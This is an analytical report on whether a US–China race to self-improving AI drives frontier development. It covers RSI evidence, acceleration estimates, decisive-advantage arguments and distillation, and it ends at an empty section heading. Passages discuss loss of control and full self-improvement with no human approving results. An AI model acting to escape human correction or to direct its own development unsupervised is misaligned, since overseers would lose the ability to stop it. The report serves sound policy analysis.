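# Is a US–China race to self-improving AI driving frontier development, and what would an agreement to avoid it need?

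## The claim and the argument behind it

A small number of companies in the United States and China do most of the work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. Many politicians, executives and commentators say that a race between the two countries drives this work. In their view, each country wants to be first to build AI that improves itself, because the first to do so would stay ahead permanently. Some add that only an agreement between the two governments could change the technology's course.

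Much policy depends on whether a US–China race is driving frontier development. If it is, a government that slows its own companies mostly gives its rival the lead. If profit and competition among American companies do more to set the pace, Washington could slow development considerably without waiting for China.

### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A lab is a company or company division that trains frontier or near-frontier models. The best-known American labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Chinese labs include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent, Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi. The leading American labs keep their models on servers they control and sell access. Chinese labs let customers download many of their models for free. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American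 Progress, a Washington think tank, describes this practice as a centerpiece of China's AI strategy.

Training and running these models takes processing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), attributes the progress of machine intelligence over any span of several years mainly to larger computers. Better algorithms matter too, but in his experience the people who find them tend to be those with the compute to do so.

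This gives the United States leverage. It restricts the export to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and China complains that these controls are an attempt to hold back its development. How much they hold it back is disputed. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's best AI chip, made in China, gave two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent from the American designer Nvidia. He thought China could afford the extra cost.

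Three more terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all of these tasks. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research and engineering that produces better AI, which then does that work even better. In full RSI, people no longer set the goals, choose the experiments or approve the results.

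### How the claim arose

The idea of runaway self-improvement is much older than the US–China rivalry over AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument is about a machine surpassing humans and does not involve competition between countries.

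Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, extended Good's argument to competition between two countries by joining it to a theory of military power. In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimated that human researchers were improving the efficiency of AI algorithms by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over a decade. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers, but he reckoned that once AI could do their jobs, the chips in service by then could run the equivalent of 100 million of them. Because these would have to share a limited supply of compute for experiments, he expected the millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress by only a factor of ten, which would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

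The rest of the argument depends on using such systems to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner compared the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He argued that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years in AI would become a lead of that size in weapons. In a fast intelligence explosion, he thought, a lead of a few months might be enough, and the leader might even be able to disable its rival's nuclear forces. He judged that China lagged but could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms, and he wanted American policy to assume that it would try.

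The idea reached Congress in November 2024, in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. It proposed multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a defense rating that would give the project national priority for supplies. It also asked for more staff to enforce export controls. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

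Aschenbrenner and the Commission both urged the United States to do something they thought it was not yet doing. Aschenbrenner complained that the government had barely begun to treat AGI as a matter of national security, and he described China's leaders as not yet aware of AGI's importance. The Commission asked Congress to start a program. Neither document is evidence that a race between states was already driving frontier development in 2024.

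Since then the labs have begun to report that self-improvement is at least partly under way. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) covered a blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called researchers' use of AI to build better AI a "larval version" of RSI. The following February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company said had helped build itself, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic reported early signs of self-improvement, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that a model would carry out the whole training of the next one before 2029. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had met, by its own metrics, its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March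 2028.

The companies do not all mean the same thing by RSI. OpenAI's policy blueprint, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026), defines it as AI development that AI itself accelerates, and reports "early signs" of it in current systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and concludes: "We are not there yet." The two statements are compatible because the definitions differ. OpenAI's blueprint also forecasts that RSI will increase competitive pressure among both developers and nations.

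By 2026, American politicians and business leaders commonly spoke of AI as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects examples, including President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Asked about a pause that September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled one out because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Politicians who talk of winning AI may be thinking of exports, jobs or drones rather than self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, explicitly links the race to recursive self-improvement (RSI). It gives the usual reasoning that the first country or company to achieve RSI would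 leave its competitors behind and make its lead unassailable.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Recursive self-improvement is close enough to plan for.
2. Whoever gets it first gains a lasting lead.
3. A side that believes this, and expects its rival to race, has reason to race.
4. Both the United States and China hold these beliefs and act on them.
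5. This contest, more than profit or rivalry among American firms, sets the pace of frontier development.

People draw two conclusions from this argument. The first is that the race is the central driver of frontier AI, meaning that without it development would be markedly slower or take a different direction. The second is that only a US–China agreement can change course.

A person can accept one of these premises and reject another. Someone may expect RSI within a few years but doubt that it would put one country permanently ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make the advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal a finished automated researcher from an American lab and start its own intelligence explosion, which is why he stressed security so heavily. Someone else may believe that the lead would last but that RSI is decades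 away.

Premise 3 is a conditional claim about what it would be reasonable to do, so whether states are in fact racing doesn't settle whether it is true. Much depends on what the winner would get. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or catch up, but they still argue against racing. The United States might lose, the race itself might start a war, and hurried safety work might lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Someone who considers loss of control a serious danger has reason to be alarmed by a rival's haste, but little reason to copy it.

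Whether each country holds these beliefs is a separate factual question. Rendall and colleagues find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post from November 2026, jacquesthibs notes that the heads of Chinese labs now talk openly about RSI, but has the impression that they take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so. A full race needs two sides that want the same prize and speed up because of each other, but one side can start racing just because it expects the other to, even if it is mistaken. The United States might therefore race against a China that was not racing, and so give China a reason to start.

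Premise 5 is a claim about causes, and it could be false even if all the other premises were true. The Center for American Progress describes two races at once, one among labs inside each country and one between the countries. Both push labs to hurry, so the hurry alone doesn't show which race is driving it. To find out, we would need to know whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would slow down markedly, or build something else, if they had no Chinese competitors. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward RSI because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He does not mention China, and his reason would hold just as well if every rival were American.

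The race can be the central driver of frontier development even if some of the premises are false. It is enough that the people who decide on budgets, chips and training runs believe that RSI is near and that the first to reach it will stay ahead, and act on that belief. But whether they are wise to race, and what an agreement would have to prevent, depend on whether they are right about the timing and the lead.

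The race supports the conclusion that only a US–China agreement can change course if four other things are also true. No government or lab could do enough alone, an agreement between the two countries would cover the developers that matter, each side would be able to tell whether the other was complying, and there is no better alternative.

Aschenbrenner accepts the race but rejects this conclusion. In *Situational Awareness* he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. With AI, a lead of months could be decisive and a secret crash program might win everything, so he expects no agreement to survive that temptation. He would have the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years, use part of it for safety if necessary,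 and offer China an agreement only once the outcome of the race was clear.

Anthropic sees the same temptation but is less pessimistic. It acknowledges that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who continued in secret while others paused could take the lead. It still wants the option of a coordinated slowdown, which in its view would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. A pause by one lab alone would change little except who is ahead.

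Someone could also want such an agreement without believing that the race with China is the main driver of frontier development. Anthropic objects to slowing down alone because the least cautious developers might catch up, and they could do so whether they were working for national power or for money.

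## What recursive self-improvement is and how far it has gone

The first premise, that RSI is close enough to plan for, is easier to defend at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. AI now does a large part of the work of building AI, and at Anthropic the models seem to be improving faster as a result. It is much less certain that this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Degrees of self-improvement

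When AI assists researchers, people decide what to try, and a model writes the code or runs the experiment. When AI leads research under supervision, a person sets the goal and reviews the result, and the model plans and carries out the work. In full recursive self-improvement, no person sets the goal or reviews the result.

A Chinese report of September 2026, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, divides the path more finely, into five levels. Its authors come from leading universities and technology companies, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the levels by what the AI controls, roughly as follows:

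1. Execution: people decide what to improve and how, and the AI carries out the changes.
2. Strategy: the AI also chooses how to pursue the improvement.
3. Experience: it also controls what it learns from, for instance by selecting among the results of its earlier attempts.
4. Deployment adaptation: it goes on adjusting itself after release, to the conditions in which people use it.
5. Inherited improvement: it improves the process of improvement itself, and its successors start from the better process.

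AI may produce better AI at the first four levels, but the method for producing it improves only at the fifth. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robotics research, illustrates the difference with a robot that learns to grasp. The robot's grip improves with practice, but the improvement is recursive only if the robot also revises how it learns.

A high level does not guarantee large gains, because a system can revise its own methods and end up no better. A system also does not need to be powerful to reach a middling level. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its robot-control software at the first three levels, although the software improves only material outside the AI model.

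*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that RSI can also take place across a whole research organization, including its people, AI agents, automated tests and data centers, and not only in a single program that rewrites its own code. On this view, RSI requires the gains from one round of research to make the next round more productive, so a growing share of work done by AI is not enough to show it.

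### When the loop speeds up

Better AI in such a loop can do more research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. The balance between these effects depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much useful AI work a given stock of chips can do.

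Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When software quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research each month. To double quality again, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), where r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes about 135% as long, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

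The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | about 7 years | about 27 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | about 2 months | about 3 years |
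| 1.9 | 72% | about 9 days | under 2 years |

The best available estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty substantial. The paper's co-authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

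Whether r is 1.2 or 1.9 strongly affects how much software must improve before progress becomes much faster. In the simple model, progress at r = 1.9 becomes ten times as fast after about seven doublings, when software is a little over a hundred times better than at the start. At r = 1.2, that takes about 20 doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. If software can't improve that much, a loop with r just above 1 could stall before it became explosive.

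The model holds the number of chips fixed because a lab can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. More doubtfully, the model also assumes that r is constant, that AI can do every research task, and that the AI researchers never have to wait for chips to run their experiments on or for a training run to finish.

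Taken literally, the row for r = 1.2 implies infinitely many doublings in about four years and seven months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such runaway growth would require the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, to shrink toward zero. If a lab needs at least three months to train each new model, it could complete at most four rounds a year, though it might still progress faster than any exponential curve.

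Ord doubts that generation times can fall that far. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but developing a better pretraining method takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI takes over the research and the loop gets shorter, then continue at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off.

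Ord points out that this could still be dangerously fast. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether an explosion is under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could be the start of an explosion, but growth rates can also keep rising in this way indefinitely without one.

He also cautions that these models describe growth in the quantity of AI labor rather than in intelligence. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Even unlimited AI labor trained this way might do badly on tasks where there is no clear way to grade the work.

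### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published several measures of how far it has automated its own research and development. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic put Claude's share for September at over 90%. These figures count code that became part of the company's software, regardless of who decided what the code should do.

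Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. It conceded that this almost certainly overstates the real gain, according to TokenFeed, and 130 employees in an internal survey estimated a fourfold boost. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argued in a piece summarized in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase in merged code implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

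The clearest sign that AI is moving from assisting research and development to leading it is Anthropic's estimate of the share that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so a bias in how those models judge AI's work would also bias the estimate.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment more directly, by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

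People still choose much of what AI systems work on and check much of their output. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted a researcher named Yang, who said current systems fall short of genuine RSI because humans decide which part of the code the AI should improve and have to check the results, since the AI too often invents something that does not work. METR found in March that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard automated test. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

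On the Chinese scale, AI does most of the coding at Anthropic and controls the strategy in perhaps a quarter of the research. It is hard to tell how closely the other labs match this. OpenAI and Google both say they use AI in almost all of their technical work, but this doesn't show how much AI does unsupervised. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) called an outside report on the labs' efforts, released in October, a "rare look".

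### Whether progress has sped up

AI can do a large share of the work while speeding it up only modestly. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go at most ten times as fast. In practice, people also spend time reviewing the AI's work.

To measure the gain at Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing the company's data on model performance, computing, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They compared models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. These scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company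 was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

The estimate depends on the method. Other ways of analyzing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores reflected, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or its newer models may be less specialized for tests than its rivals' are.

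Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

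Reasoning models offer a rival explanation for the timing. Around 2024 the labs began to build these models, using reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that capabilities accelerated at about that time on three of the four measures it examined. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, and this might be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later. If AI assistance had added a further speed-up, the industry's best models should be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

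This is a good objection, and the published evidence does not refute it. METR accepted that something besides AI helped start the acceleration, so the disagreement is over what has sustained it since. The data that might settle that question are mostly confidential.

Critics also object that the companies are rating themselves. Anthropic, however, has been more cautious in its claims than METR, an outside evaluator. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that the speed had doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

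Anthropic's safety policy also defines a point of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. The October filing includes a warning that the company "may imminently meet" this definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

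### The pretraining record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that this loss tracks the underlying progress of AI better than the varied techniques that labs build on top of pretraining. He acknowledges that publishing it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

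OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

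The record measures how good the models are, but not who or what improved them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, on computers that had since grown. The published numbers fit this account fairly well. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, about as much as the first line falls in three and a half years, which suggests that it barely changed between GPT-4 and early 2026. Catching up after such a pause would make loss fall very steeply, but only for a while.

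The drop in loss is also out of line with other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers found no matching break in OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index in December. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Capability can also rise without a drop in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and also noted that pretraining loss misses such gains.

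So the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Pachocki said an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but this is a forecast, based partly on an analogy with what AI has done in mathematics.

### What could hold it back

Many of the doubts about an intelligence explosion concern compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of them will be waiting to run experiments. Aschenbrenner already allowed for this when he estimated a tenfold speed-up.

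Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the problem in 2025. Chan and colleagues take the limited data to mean that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments would have to grow this way if methods that work on small models often failed on large ones. But labs already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. Nobody outside the labs, and perhaps nobody inside them, has the data to settle the question.

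Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, breaks the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The compute objection applies to the second link. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace through extra AI labor if a shortage of chips made labor nearly useless. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the objection. He still thinks that compute could become the limit a little later, and that some algorithms may work, and so be discovered, only on larger computers than before.

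Davidson's reply depends on METR being right that AI labor caused most of the acceleration. It also draws on a period when Anthropic was presumably still adding chips, whereas the simple model describes what would happen if the company stopped. He changed his mind only slightly about this link, and calls an explosion "far from inevitable", but he changed his mind a great deal about how soon AI will automate AI research.

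Other limits may matter as much. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, labs now get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method suits AI research well because an agent can quickly test whether a change improves a model. It is harder to use in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive. The longest training runs take three months or more, though labs can keep improving a finished model in the meantime. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, in which case the speed at which people do them would limit overall progress.

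The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion often rests on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth, according to a summary in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Experience in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development supports his objection, because keeping up the same rate of progress in those fields has taken more and more researchers as the easier ideas ran out.

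Proponents reply that AI would supply those researchers. In the simple model, ideas get harder to find whatever the value of r, but growth still accelerates when r is above 1 because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Ho and Whitfill's estimates therefore partly address Thorstad's objection. But they are based on limited data from a time when people did the research, and the lower estimates would fall below 1 if r declined modestly as the best ideas ran out. Proponents have less left to prove than before, but they have not yet met the burden of proof that Thorstad places on them.

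### How soon

The predicted dates for full automation have moved earlier during 2026. In February, Kwa published a simple model that predicted the automation of 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. By September, Chan and colleagues had cited tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects lasting months by mid-2028. After METR's report on Anthropic, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave a naive extrapolation that put full RSI less than a year away. It also noted that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could still appear.

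The shortest of these forecasts assumes that the acceleration METR found will compound, which may not happen if nostalgebraist is right about its cause. But Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Planning therefore has to begin well before RSI arrives, and even a government that trusted only Kwa's forecast of 2032 would have good reason to start now.

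## Whether the first to get there would stay ahead

The second premise is that if RSI arrives within a few years, the first country to reach it would stay ahead for good. But that country could have a lead without being able to widen it, or widen it without making it permanent.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A lead is temporary if rivals can close it by continuing their own research or copying the leader's. It compounds if being ahead widens the lead, as might happen if each AI system did the research that produced a better one. It is decisive if rivals can no longer resist the leader or catch up. There are many degrees in between.

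A temporary lead compounds only if AI keeps speeding up research and the leader keeps its discoveries from reaching its rivals. A compounding lead becomes decisive only if the leader also turns better AI into power over the other side, for instance through weapons the other side can't answer. The leader has to do this before the rival catches up or attacks, and has to stay in control of the AI throughout. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an overview of the debate, describes a possible "phase change" after which the leader could hold its advantage indefinitely. It attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the idea that a leader could make a temporary lead durable in this way.

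### Two developers six months apart

A simple example shows how much depends on these conditions. One developer is six months ahead of another, and each developer's research triples in speed once its AI crosses a certain threshold. We can compare the two by measuring capability in months of progress at the old pace.

When the leader crosses the threshold, it is six months of progress ahead. Over the next three months the leader makes nine months' worth of progress and the follower makes three, so the gap grows to 12 months. Six months after the leader crossed, the gap is 18 months and the follower reaches the threshold. The table shows how the gap changes under different assumptions.

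| Assumption | Gap at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower never speeds up | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| The follower speeds up threefold on reaching the threshold | 6 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Each developer's speed-up lasts six months, then ends | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Each developer speeds up threefold again six months after crossing the threshold | 6 | 12 | 18 | 54 |
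| The leader's methods leak after three months, and the follower needs a month to apply them | 6 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

A leak narrows the gap most. In month 4, the follower reaches the level the leader had in month 3. By then, the leader has advanced as far in one month as it used to in three. From then on, the follower is one month behind.

If the speed-ups continue, the gap in capability triples every six months, but the follower still reaches each level exactly six months after the leader. Faster growth makes the six-month lead matter more but doesn't lengthen it. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to use that time to disarm its rival or otherwise stop it. The leader could also lengthen its lead by spending money earned by its better AI on chips the follower never got, a possibility the example leaves out.

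### The case for a lasting lead

Situational Awareness gives the fullest account of how a leader might use such a window. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics, so that robots could build factories that make more robots. He thinks the economy might then grow by tens of percent a year, letting the leader outproduce its rival as well as outthink it. Better sensors could find even the quietest nuclear submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could enter the rival's territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, while factories built thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this process. In his fastest scenario, though, the leader needs few factories, because superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down the rival's military.

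*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages a state could gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the winner's will. The paper compares a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. It argues that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, whereas an ordinary new weapon gives an edge in one area.

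The distinction therefore matters for the second premise. Subnuclear dominance would be a great advantage, but a nuclear-armed loser would survive and could keep building its own AI. The winner could prevent that only with something close to a strategic monopoly.

The size of the lead also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who favor racing seem to assume that at some level, an AI could overpower any rival even one level below it. But it might take an AI at level 30 to overpower a rival at level 15, and then a lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress had become extremely fast. The paper also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work on earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

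### Theft and copying

Aschenbrenner's own warning about theft from poorly secured American labs is one of the best reasons to doubt that a lead would last. He thought a thief less cautious than the lab it stole from might even get to superintelligence first.

Security has not been easy to fix. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a framework with five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick repairs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Cutting a project's computers off from outside networks and watching its staff closely would help, but might put off the best researchers. Moving everything to a few secure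 sites would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

Rivals can learn a lot without stealing anything. Researchers change employers, and developers publish methods and whole models. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture, with a few lines of code changed. A lab that believed it was in a race would publish less, much as Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

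Distillation falls between open publication and theft. A developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a smaller "student". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appealed to teams short of computing power because they could reuse one expensive query many times.

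Distillation, or training one model on another's output, is legal and common elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing ones. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI, as quoted by CyberScoop. The agencies also recognized distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

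It is disputed how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each account comes from people close to one side, and neither includes a figure. The second is more consistent with how distillation works. Distillation can transfer selected skills but can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs a capable model of its own to train.

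Distillation can also help a follower only up to a point. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). And a developer can only distill a model it can query, so an American lab could prevent distillation of its best model by reserving it for its own research, though it would give up the revenue from selling access. How easily Chinese companies have kept up so far may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen after RSI, when keeping up might depend on independent research or on stealing the model itself.

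### The measured gap

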